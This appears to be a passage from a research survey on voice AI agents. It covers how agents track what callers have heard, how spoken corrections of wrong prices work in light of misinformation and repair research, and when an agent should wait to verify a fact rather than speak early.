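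Wang and colleagues tested this on 108 interruptions they designed so that the meaning depended on what the caller had heard. A version that only cancelled the reply interpreted 25.0% of them correctly, compared with 96.3% for PACE. The test shows that the method works on the problem it was built for, but it doesn't measure how often such interruptions occur in ordinary calls. On 200 interruptions from an existing benchmark, reply quality was practically unchanged.

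Other systems keep similar records. *Voice-Light* builds its conversation history only from audio that the user's browser confirms it has played, with a report every 80 ms. Chen and colleagues attach each word to its audio and add the word to the history only after sending that audio to the user's device, a slightly weaker test than confirmed playback. Provisional output is older than language models. The survey *Voice Agents* describes early dialogue systems that stored partial interpretations as linked units, which they could revise or commit as more speech arrived.

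Developers may know how many seconds of a reply have played without knowing which words the user has heard. OpenAI's Realtime API lets them cut the unplayed part of a reply from the conversation, but their software has to work out where playback stopped. *Souffleur* (2026), a system that shows a voice conversation on a screen, uses OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1. The text of each reply arrives before its audio, with no timing for individual words, so the system estimates when each word is spoken by assuming a rate of 15 characters a second. In τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues assume that if half the audio has played, the user has heard half the text.

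These estimates are least reliable when a single word is crucial. At an estimated 15 characters a second, the price in "A first visit costs 120 dollars" begins after 1.3 seconds, but if the voice actually speaks 12 characters a second, it begins after 1.7. A caller who interrupts at 1.5 seconds has not heard the price, but the record would show that they had started to hear it. Where exact timings exist, PACE can avoid this error by counting only complete phrases as heard.

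For actions that the agent can't undo, Wang and colleagues recommend a stricter rule under which the software doesn't carry out a booking or payment until the caller's device has played the proposal. They included this rule in PACE's design but tested only the part that handles audio.

Even an exact playback record cannot show whether the user was listening. Wang and colleagues use "heard" to mean only that the device played the words. A caller who was looking for a pen when the agent said "sorry, 180" may miss the correction and write down 120.

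## Does a later correction undo what the listener heard?

A clinic's voice agent that has quoted the wrong price can correct it mid-sentence ("A first visit costs 120, sorry, 180 dollars") or in a later turn, after the caller has replied. The clinic can also send a correction after the call. When people talk to each other, they very often fix a mistake before the listener has had a chance to respond, according to conversation research reviewed in *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021).

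### Repairs in the same sentence

A listener who hears "120, sorry, 180" has to work out which words to drop. Ferreira, Lau and Bailey (2004) describe two rules that Levelt proposed for doing this. If the repair begins with a word the speaker has already used, the listener goes back to that word and continues from there. If it begins with a new word, the listener goes back to the last word of the same grammatical type.

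The second rule gives the right result for "120, sorry, 180", but it can fail when the repair comes late. Suppose the agent says "A first visit costs 120 dollars and takes 40 minutes, sorry, 180." The last number before the repair is 40, so the caller could conclude that the visit takes 180 minutes. The agent can avoid this by repeating "costs", as in "Sorry, it costs 180 dollars."

Listeners can recognise a repair before its first word is over, but by then they have processed the mistake. In an experiment by Brennan and Schober that Ferreira and colleagues review, people followed spoken instructions to pick a coloured shape. They made fewer errors when the speaker broke off partway through the wrong colour than when the speaker said the whole word, and fewer still when an "uh" followed the broken-off word. A voice agent can rarely stop that early. Giga's checker, for example, takes about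 three seconds, so when a wrong price comes early in the reply, the caller has usually heard all of it before the check finishes.

Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether a replaced word still affects how listeners judge a sentence. They had 40 students listen to sentences and judge whether each was grammatical, and told them not to mark a sentence down just because it contained a hesitation. Some sentences had a verb like "put", which needs a destination, and others had a verb like "drop", which doesn't. The table shows an example of each type with the average score for all sentences of that type.

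| What the listener heard | Judged grammatical (%) |
|---|---|
| "Simon says you should drop the frog." | 93.0 |
| "Simon says you should put, uh, drop the frog." | 86.4 |
| "Simon says you should put the frog." | 50.9 |
| "Simon says you should drop, uh, put the frog." | 54.2 |

Hearing "put" before the speaker replaced it made a correct sentence sound worse, while hearing "drop" before the speaker replaced it made a faulty sentence sound slightly better. A general dislike of hesitations would have lowered both scores, so the listeners seem to have kept part of the verb that the speaker took back.

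Lau and Ferreira (2005), in *Lingering effects of disfluent material on comprehension of garden path sentences*, report a similar result with harder sentences. Listeners were more likely to accept "The little girl chosen, uh, selected for the role celebrated" than the same sentence with "picked" in place of "chosen". "Chosen" can only mean that someone chose the girl, which is the correct reading, and it still helped listeners after the speaker replaced it. Lau and Ferreira conclude that listeners keep the structure they have already built and lay the new verb over it.

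These traces are small and concern grammar. "120" and "180" fit the same sentence equally well, and the experiments did not test which of two facts a listener believed afterwards. Most callers who hear a clear repair such as "120, sorry, 180" probably believe the number is 180, but that is a guess based on how well people cope with repairs in everyday talk.

Callers are unlikely to notice an error if the agent doesn't correct it. In *SPACER*, Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) took 1,056 utterances from recorded conversations, including 576 in which the speaker had said a wrong word and then replaced it. They removed the corrections, showed transcripts to 66 people, and asked them to replace any word that seemed wrong. Participants changed a word in 45% of their responses to the utterances that had contained a correction, compared with 22% for those that the speakers had not corrected.

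Fewer than 45% must have found the speaker's actual mistake, because that figure includes changes to other words. One speaker had corrected "east coast" to "northeast coast", but a participant left "east" and changed "fish store" to "tourist store". Participants were more likely to correct a word that didn't fit its context or that sounded like a more plausible one. No word in "A first visit costs 120 dollars" has either problem. The participants also had time to reread, which a caller doesn't have.

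### The warehouse fire

A retraction comes after the utterance has ended, when the listener has already taken in the false statement. Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on information they know has been corrected, a pattern called the continued influence effect. Most experiments on it follow a design from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994).

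American psychology students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire, which may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read that it had been empty. A control group read only that the closet was empty. Everyone then answered questions about what they remembered and how they explained the fire.

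Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but those who had read about the paint and gas were more likely to use them to explain the fire. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) reports a large difference of 1.52 standard deviations.

Johnson and Seifert found that readers who received a correction immediately relied on the false detail as often as those who received it later. A voice agent that retracts a price in its next sentence may therefore gain less from correcting itself quickly than a designer would expect. The finding is also evidence against earlier theories, in which the effect occurs because people struggle to trace and change every conclusion they drew before the correction. If that were the cause, an immediate correction should work better, because readers would have had less time to draw conclusions.

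Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the paint and gas. The group that had read the false detail gave those answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60, and the control group gave them 15.8. Spreading the points evenly would have given them 15, so the control group barely favoured the false explanation. The effect was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the size found in the original experiment. Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.29.

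In another version, Connor Desai and Reimers (2019, *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*) gave their control group a correction without the original error. It said that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas cylinders had actually been empty. These participants mentioned paint and gas as often as those who had read the error first. Connor Desai and Reimers favour the explanation that the correction itself gave participants the idea. Laurent and colleagues object that people may think of flammable materials without prompting, and that the correction may simply have worked.

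If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, a voice agent should not apologise for a wrong price that the caller's device has not yet played. Saying "Sorry, it's 180, not 120" would tell the caller the wrong price for the first time.

The average effect across many studies is small. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence of r = −0.05, a correlation where 0 would mean that corrections removed the influence entirely. This is about 0.1 standard deviations, far below the warehouse results. The effect could still vary widely between situations.

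Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found across 65 comparisons that corrections have a moderate effect on belief (r = 0.35). The effect was much larger for misinformation that researchers had invented (0.48) than for claims already in circulation (0.14). Researchers still disagree about some kinds of correction. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their meta-analysis of scientific claims against critics who are more optimistic about corrections.

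### What makes a retraction work better

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* that a false statement stays in memory alongside its correction, and the two compete. On one account, people keep relying on the false statement because they never properly connected the correction to it. On another, they store the correction but later recall the false statement without it, because the false statement comes to mind more easily. Findings that this reliance is stronger in older people and after longer delays support the second account.

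The most useful thing to add to a correction is another explanation to replace the one it removes. Readers who learn only that the closet was empty have no other cause for the fire, so they still use the paint and gas to explain it. If they also learn of evidence of arson, they rely less on the old explanation.

This matters for an agent whose database is slow. Once the record has arrived, the agent can say "It's 180 dollars, not 120." Until then, it can only say "Please ignore the price I gave you, I'm still checking." This gives the caller no replacement price, so they may go on using 120 as the best available estimate.

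Most of the evidence suggests that repeating the wrong price helps a correction, although designers might worry that it would make the error more memorable. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which corrections worked better when they reminded readers of the original error, probably because the reminder makes the conflict obvious. Ecker and colleagues recommend repeating the error only once, with a warning first, and ending on the correct information. For the clinic, that could be "A first visit costs 180 dollars. I was wrong when I said 120. It's 180."

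Explaining how the mistake happened seems to add little to a correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* found that telling people whether an error was deliberate or accidental may be no more effective than just saying the information is false. An agent that says "I answered before the record had loaded" may be honest, but the explanation probably won't help the caller remember 180.

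Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were more successful when they came from the source of the error, which favours having the agent correct itself. Corrections were less successful when they came after a delay, when the source of the error had seemed credible, or when people had heard the error several times. If an agent states a wrong price, includes it in a total and repeats it when confirming the booking, the listener has heard the error three times before the correction.

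The finding about delay seems to conflict with Johnson and Seifert's result for immediate corrections. Both could be true if a few minutes of reading makes little difference but longer gaps matter more.

### Is a price easier to correct than a story?

Most of this research uses written reports about events with a hidden cause. A price should be easier to correct, partly because 180 obviously replaces 120. People also tend to resist corrections that threaten their values, but the caller has no political or personal stake in the visit costing 120. And the caller has only just learned the price, so it resembles the invented facts that Walter and Murphy found easiest to correct.

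But callers also draw conclusions from a price. Someone who hears 120 may decide that the clinic is cheaper than one that charges 150, and stop looking. When the agent corrects the price to 180, the caller has to remember to redo that comparison. A caller could repeat the new price correctly and still think of the clinic as the cheaper one. Something similar happened in the warehouse experiment, where people remembered the correction but still used the wrong information to explain the fire.

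Ecker and colleagues also cite studies in which false information, even after it was corrected, continued to influence how much people would pay for a product. A test of voice agents should therefore ask callers what they plan to do as well as what the visit costs.

Other premature statements may be harder to correct than a wrong price. If an agent says that an insurer rejected a claim because a form was missing, and later says that the form was there all along, the caller no longer has an explanation for the rejection. This is much more like the warehouse fire, and the agent would need to find the real reason before its correction could work well.

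### Hearing a correction

In *Listening to Misinformation while Driving* (2023), Sanderson, Bowden and colleagues tested spoken corrections on people in a driving simulator. When participants also did a maths task as the correction played, hearing it once had no effect. Several corrections worked better than one. Callers don't usually do maths while driving, but many use a voice agent because their hands or eyes are busy, and they may be changing lanes when they hear a quick "sorry, 180".

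Readers can give a correction extra time. Wong and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read news-style reports, and found that corrections took more effort to process than other text. They also found tentative evidence that students who read more slowly were less influenced by the error, but only when the correction did not repeat it. A listener can't slow the agent down or reread the last sentence, and has to ask the agent to repeat it.

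Listening also seems to produce a shallower understanding. The American Marketing Association's *How Does Listening Versus Reading Alter Consumers' Interpretations of News* describes research in which people heard or read about a health product with both risks and benefits. Listeners were more likely to recall the dangers, while readers had a more balanced memory. The difference grew when listeners were distracted. This bias may not apply to a price, which is less emotional than a health risk, but someone who is only half listening can easily miss a correction.

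The sound of a voice also affects how reliable the speaker seems. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, played 880 pairs of made-up words to each of 20 French speakers. Software had randomly varied the words' pitch, loudness and length. In one session the listeners chose which word in each pair sounded more certain, and in another which sounded more dishonest. Words with a falling pitch, a louder start and a faster pace sounded both more certain and more honest. In later experiments, speakers of other languages made similar judgements, and these features affected how well people remembered spoken words.

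Goupil and colleagues used made-up words, so they did not test whether a confident tone makes people believe a false statement, though it seems likely to help. When a person is unsure of a price, hesitation or a rising pitch may alert the listener. A synthetic voice can say "120 dollars" in the same firm tone whether the figure comes from the clinic's records or has no source.

A correction may even sound less certain than the mistake. In an experiment by Brennan and Williams that Ferreira and colleagues describe, listeners judged that speakers were less sure of answers that contained hesitations. If an agent smoothly states "A first visit costs 120 dollars" and then adds "Um, actually, sorry, it's 180", the wrong price sounds more convincing. The hesitation is still useful because it signals a correction. A designer could keep the "Um, actually, sorry" but have the synthesiser say the new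 price firmly and a little more slowly than the rest.

### Trust after a correction

Sen and Lee (2026) found in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* that an agent may lose less trust by correcting its own mistakes than by leaving someone else to correct them. This is relevant to companies that might hesitate to let their agents admit mistakes in case callers stop trusting them.

In one study, 120 people typed messages to a chatbot called Drew. After friendly small talk, Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. More small talk followed, and then participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. Afterwards, they rated Drew on a scale from 1 to 7.

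| Who corrected Drew's claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, although groups of 40 are too small to rule out modest differences. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and others saw the original error as a mistake made in good faith. The more participants liked Drew and confided in it, the more their beliefs changed, but only when Drew delivered the correction.

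Sen and Lee say that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. Their design doesn't quite show this, because every group saw an error and participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end. Drew could have lost some trust in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself. The degrees of freedom in the analysis imply that the ratings come from 102 people rather than 120.

Drew's correction was also much longer than anything a clinic's agent would say. It repeated the claim, asked for the participant's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited the participant to reflect. Callers may not give an agent the same credit for saying "Sorry, it's 180." A wrong price can also cost the caller money, while a mistake about spinach is harmless to most people.

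Sen and Lee review earlier work with mixed results. Bluvstein and colleagues found that people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable and more humanlike than agents that made none. But in research with robots, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. Showing that the system had improved worked better, and could raise trust above its starting level. A voice agent may look conscientious if it corrects one price, but it will probably look unreliable if it corrects three in a single call, however well it apologises.

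More trust can sometimes hurt the caller. If people think more highly of an agent because it corrected one mistake, they may be less likely to question the next figure, which could be wrong and go uncorrected.

None of these experiments had a voice agent retract a claim during a live call. RelayS2S's 63.2% recovery rate does not measure callers' reactions, because an AI judge rated the replies and no caller heard them. The evidence on how well callers would accept a spoken retraction therefore comes from people who read news reports, typed to a chatbot or listened to prepared recordings.

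### Corrections that the caller never hears

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants received the correction, but a caller may not hear a voice agent's correction. In the clinic example, the price record arrives one second after the agent says 120 dollars. People usually start replying within about half a second, so the caller may already be saying "Great, book it" when the agent receives the correct price of 180 dollars.

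The agent can then talk over the caller or wait for a pause. If it talks over the caller, the correction competes with the caller's speech, much as the maths task competed with the corrections in the driving simulator. If it waits, the caller may finish speaking and hang up before hearing the correction. After its fix, Retell checked calls without a transfer and found that the caller had hung up in most of them, so an agent can lose the chance to finish what it was doing.

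A correction has to reach the caller and then change the caller's mind:

share left with the wrong price = 1 − (share who hear the correction × share of those who accept it)

As an invented example, suppose 70% of callers hear the retraction and 95% of those accept it. 33.5% of callers would still have the wrong price. Wording that persuaded everyone who heard it would reduce this only to 30%, while reaching 90% of callers with the original wording would reduce it to 14.5%. If a price is as easy to correct as it seems, failing to reach the caller will do more harm than the continued influence effect.

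A message after the call can reach people who have hung up. Unlike with speech, the caller can reread it and doesn't have to remember the price. The web page in Sen and Lee's experiment reduced the false belief about as much as the chatbot did. But their participants saw the page as part of the study, while a caller may ignore a text message or read it too late. The delay may also weaken the correction, as Walter and Tukachinsky found.

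The wording of the message matters too. A routine confirmation that lists "First visit: 180 dollars" has the right price but doesn't make clear that the agent's price was wrong. A caller who notices the difference might assume that the 180 dollars includes an extra charge, or that the agent offered a discount. "The price is 180 dollars, not the 120 dollars our agent gave you on the phone" is harder to misunderstand.

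A correction may come too late even if the caller reads and believes it. Suppose a voice agent quotes 120 dollars for a clinic visit that costs 180, and the clinic later sends a message with the right price. By then the caller may have cancelled an appointment at another clinic that charges 150 dollars. The caller also agreed to the visit at 120 dollars, so the first clinic still has to either honour that price or ask whether the caller wants the visit at 180.

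## When is it better to wait?

If the clinic honours its agent's 120-dollar quote, it loses 60 dollars to spare the caller about a second of silence. A shop's agent that gets an opening time wrong does much less damage. A simple comparison of costs can help a designer decide when an agent should state a fact before checking it. Speaking early is cheaper if

w × t > p × ((1 − r) × C + r × k)

The left side is the loss from waiting, where w is the loss per second and t is the number of seconds saved by answering early. The right side is the expected loss from a wrong claim, where p is the chance that the early claim is wrong and r is the chance that a correction arrives and the caller accepts it in time. The loss from an error is C if the caller acts on it and k if the agent corrects it first.

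The table gives two worked examples with invented figures: w = $0.05, t = 3, p = 0.04, r = 0.6 and k = $0.10.

| | Medical charge | Shop's opening time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on the error (C) | $40 | $2 |
| Cost of waiting | 0.05 × 3 = $0.15 | 0.05 × 3 = $0.15 |
| Expected loss from speaking early | 0.04 × (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 0.10) = $0.64 | 0.04 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.10) = $0.03 |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Speak |

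With these figures, waiting is cheaper when acting on the error would cost more than about $9. If the check takes only one second, roughly what a tool call added in the freight test by Popoca Moran and colleagues, the threshold falls to about $3.

The result for the medical charge is hard to overturn. With the other figures unchanged, speaking early would be cheaper only if fewer than 1% of early claims were wrong, or if more than 91% of corrections succeeded. The shop's result depends more on the value placed on each second of waiting. A cost of $0.05 a second is $180 an hour, far more than most people earn, so it can cover annoyance and the risk that the caller hangs up as well as the caller's time. At $0.01 a second, the two choices cost about the same.

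### What the formula leaves out

Checking does not remove every error. Moshi, for example, often misreported a correct document, so p should include only the errors that a check would prevent. If 1% of checked answers were still wrong, waiting would prevent three errors in a hundred instead of four. For the medical charge, waiting would still be worth about $0.48.

The formula also doesn't account for who pays. The company benefits from shorter calls, while the caller may pay the $40. A company that counted only a tenth of the caller's loss would set C at $4, estimate the expected loss at $0.07, and have its agent speak early. The formula leaves out lost trust too. A caller who discovers one wrong price may doubt the agent's correct answers or stop using it, and the company may never trace that loss back to the early claim.

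The formula also considers only two choices, guessing and waiting. For the medical charge, it would seem to justify guessing if the lookup took longer than about 13 seconds, because the harm from waiting would then exceed the expected loss from a guess. Even then, the agent could say that it doesn't have the price yet and offer to send it later. It could also make the wait less unpleasant with a hold sound or a short phrase, which lowers w without stating a price.

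### How long will people wait?

The formula applies the same penalty to every second of waiting. *Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers* uses a similar model for people in a phone queue, who weigh the value of the service against a penalty that rises steadily with time. But within a conversation, the first few seconds of waiting seem to do little harm, and later ones more.

Fröhlich (2005), in *Dealing with System Response Times in Interactive Speech Applications*, added delays to an Austrian phone service for news, weather and email, and tested it with 32 people. Participants found silences of up to four seconds very pleasant if the system had first said something like "OK". In a separate test with 12 of them, nobody repeated a command during a four-second silence, but one repeat occurred at eight seconds and three at 12. Fröhlich recommends filling any silence from four seconds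 on, and never leaving one longer than eight. Participants signalled that they would wait an average of 35 seconds for an item of one kind of content and 45 for another, but Fröhlich set the absolute maximum wait at 30.

More recent experiments point to a similar limit for silence. In the virtual-reality study by Maslych and colleagues, characters that replied after four seconds without a filler seemed slower than those that replied after 1.5 seconds, but participants did not rate them significantly lower on engagement, competence or willingness to talk again. At 6.5 seconds, all three ratings were significantly lower than at 1.5.

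Sogemeier, Forster and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Timing*, had six experts use a voice assistant in a driving simulator. The experts rated a delay of 1.5 seconds best and disagreed most about shorter ones. The researchers suggest limiting delays to five seconds.

People may accept a much slower system if its answers are good. *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (2022) tested a smart speaker whose answers came mostly from human workers and took an average of 17.7 seconds. Most users agreed that the answers were accurate but slow. Nine users rated the system's overall quality 3.67 out of 5 on average.

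Companies that sell voice technology often set stricter limits. Hamming AI's *How to Optimize Latency in Voice Agents* calls any delay over 800 ms sluggish and says callers start to lose interest after 1.5 seconds. All three agents in the freight test had median delays above two seconds, so by that standard callers would start to lose interest while waiting for most replies. Unlike participants in an experiment, who have agreed to stay, real callers can hang up. No controlled study seems to link the length of a single pause to the chance that they do.

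### Announced waits and difficult questions

Most research on abandoned calls concerns people queuing for human staff, who wait minutes rather than seconds. Using data from a medium-sized call centre, Yu, Allon and Bassamboo (2017) estimate in *How Do Delay Announcements Shape Customer Behavior?* that announcements change how much callers mind each minute of waiting, and that callers mind it less when the announcement is associated with a longer wait. In the formula, w would fall as the announced wait grew.

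Announcing a wait time can backfire if the actual wait is longer. Webb, Yu and Bretthauer (2020), in *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time*, found that for each minute past the announced time, the rate at which callers hung up rose by up to 52%, and those who stayed took up to 21 seconds longer to serve.

In *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements*, Yu, Allon and Bassamboo (2021) studied two call centres of an Israeli bank, partly through a field experiment. When waits reached about 90 seconds, callers were loss averse, meaning that waiting longer than they expected bothered them more than waiting less by the same amount pleased them. In their simulations, it was still better to announce waits.

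If callers react the same way over seconds, an agent that expects a lookup to take eight seconds should announce ten rather than five. It should also announce the wait in words, since Fröhlich's participants liked hearing a voice give the remaining time over music but disliked a tone whose changing pitch was meant to convey it.

People may also allow more time for a question that seems to need thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks to do with a text chatbot that began replying after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did, although GPT-4o wrote them all. Many took the longer delays as a sign of deliberation, but some became frustrated or doubted the chatbot's reliability.

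Tan and colleagues expect a delay to look more like incompetence when the question is simple and factual, but they did not test this. A caller may therefore be more willing to wait to hear which insurance plan suits them than to hear when a shop opens. However, participants in the study read the answers, and callers may react differently to silence on a phone line. The result also suggests that people can mistake a slow answer for a carefully checked one.

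### Choosing the amount of reasoning

OpenAI sets GPT-Realtime-2's reasoning effort to "low" by default. It presents the choice of levels as a balance between quick replies to straightforward requests and more deliberate reasoning for complex ones. Its prompting guide recommends starting most deployed voice agents at "low", then adjusting for the task's complexity, the tolerance for delay and the consequences of failure. The last two correspond roughly to w and C. The guide suggests minimal effort for timers, low for order lookups, medium for technical support, high for deciding whether to escalate a case, and "xhigh" for critical triage.

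The formula also gives a rough price for extra reasoning. On the spoken puzzles in Big Bench Audio, high reasoning effort cut GPT-Realtime-2's errors by about 25 percentage points compared with minimal effort, but added 1.2 seconds, which costs $0.06 at $0.05 a second. If no errors are corrected, the extra reasoning is worthwhile when an error costs more than about $0.24. But those puzzles all require reasoning, and more reasoning won't help an agent give an opening time it hasn't looked up.

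A single setting may not suit a whole call, since a caller might ask for the opening hours and then dispute a bill. OpenAI's guide therefore suggests telling the model to answer simple lookups without reasoning but to reason before troubleshooting or choosing between tools. For GPT‑Live's background model, OpenAI recommends starting with GPT-6 Luna, trying GPT-6 Sol for harder work, and comparing their answer quality and delay.

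### Confirmations, hold sounds and callbacks

Asking for confirmation adds a delay before an action where a mistake could be serious. OpenAI's guide for GPT-Realtime-2 says an agent can make low-risk lookups immediately but should confirm account changes, purchases and cancellations. Before charging a card, for example, the agent should state the amount, such as $248.16, and ask whether to proceed. The guide warns against confirming everything, which would slow down harmless lookups.

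Reading details back lets the caller catch anything the agent misheard. In the freight test, the two cascades had error rates of about 13% on spoken amounts, compared with just under 3% for GPT‑Live. But the caller can't catch a false price this way, because they don't know the real one.

The agent can also misinterpret the caller's answer. Popoca Moran and colleagues had their simulated caller say "ok" while the agent was still talking, as people do to show they are listening. The agent treated this as agreement in 3 of 15 calls with the Pipecat cascade and 2 of 15 with LiveKit, but in none with GPT‑Live. A confirmation therefore works only if the agent waits for a clear answer to the whole question.

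Hold sounds suit waits of several seconds. They reassure callers that the line is still open and, unlike many filler phrases, imply nothing about the answer. Eleven of Fröhlich's participants compared five-second sounds and found music more appropriate than a ticking clock, pouring water or synthetic ticks. Adverts worked badly, and many participants suspected that the adverts were delaying the service. When the system gave tips about other voice commands, in 8 of 26 cases the person thought it had misunderstood and repeated the command.

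For a lookup that could take longer than Fröhlich's 30-second maximum, the agent can offer to call back or send a text. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes Polaris, Hippocratic AI's system for phone conversations with patients, which can send text messages, transfer calls and schedule appointments. A clinic's agent that can send texts could say, "I don't have the price yet. Shall I text it to you?" The caller can then do something else, which makes the wait much less of a burden, though they may miss the message.

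### The case for speed

Mukherjee and colleagues call delay "a safety constraint" in clinical phone calls. They argue that silence and interruptions can damage a patient's trust and obscure signs that matter for diagnosis. They aim for the language model to produce its first token in about half a second, so that the patient hears a reply within about one second.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, makes a similar argument about healthcare and crisis calls. People in distress listen for signs that the other person is calm and present, so a quick reply meets a psychological need. This seems plausible, but the benchmark scores text conversations, so it doesn't show how much harm a delay causes.

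Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents, considers an extra 500 to 600 ms per turn more than enough to frustrate users, so it has made lookups faster. Its software starts retrieving information while a small model is still identifying the topic, and returns raw passages instead of summaries. Salesforce says these changes cut the delay from several seconds to about half a second. In the formula, a faster lookup reduces t, which makes speaking early less attractive.

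Some tests also treat a slow reply as a failure. In *Inquesto Score* (2026), an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 broke no policies and kept all its promises. It scored 66 when the test ignored failures that only the audio revealed, but its full score was 26, mainly because most of its calls contained a reply that took longer than three seconds. The drop shows how heavily the test penalises delay, but not whether callers would have preferred a faster agent that made more mistakes.

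Most of these arguments support responding quickly, which an agent can do without stating an unchecked fact. The strongest reason to state a fact before checking it is that the caller wants it now and an error would do very little harm, as with the shop's opening time.

### The case for checking first

The survey *Voice Agents* argues that developers should separate the moment when a caller seems to have stopped speaking from the moment when the agent has enough evidence to act, which it calls the commitment boundary. The agent can still revise its interpretation before that boundary, but afterwards it may already have changed a record or started a payment based on it. The survey also says agents should check the result of an action before reporting it. OpenAI follows the same principle in its rule that GPT‑Live should wait for a price before stating it.

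Hippocratic AI emphasizes speed, but its Polaris system also pauses to verify before sensitive actions. When Polaris books an appointment, separate software can query the scheduling system during the call and correct any mismatch. Mukherjee and colleagues report booking error rates of 13.7% for the main model alone and 0.1% for the full system. These are the company's own figures. The full system also has many other components, so the check may not account for the whole improvement.

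Waiting longer can improve a score even on a test that penalises slow replies. *Inquesto Score* also tested one language model with different lengths of silence before the agent treated the caller's turn as finished. The score rose from 24 with a 400 ms wait to 39 with 700 ms and 45 with 1,100 ms. The shortest wait led to more interruptions and more answers to incomplete requests. These results concern when to start replying rather than when to state a fact, but they show that cutting delay can cause errors.

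Some vendors argue against a single speed target. Parloa's *The latency paradox* treats speed as a budget and warns that an agent built only to reply within 200 ms could sound more artificial. Speechmatics argues that the type of task should determine how hard a developer pushes for speed.

Polaris applies this idea to one-word answers. A speech recogniser can easily confuse "no" with "now" or "five" with "fine", and in a medical call such a mistake could be serious. When the recogniser returns a single word, another model compares it with similar-sounding words and picks the one that best fits the conversation. Mukherjee and colleagues report that this reduced errors on single words from 2.4% to 0.2% and added a 100 ms delay to one-word answers only.
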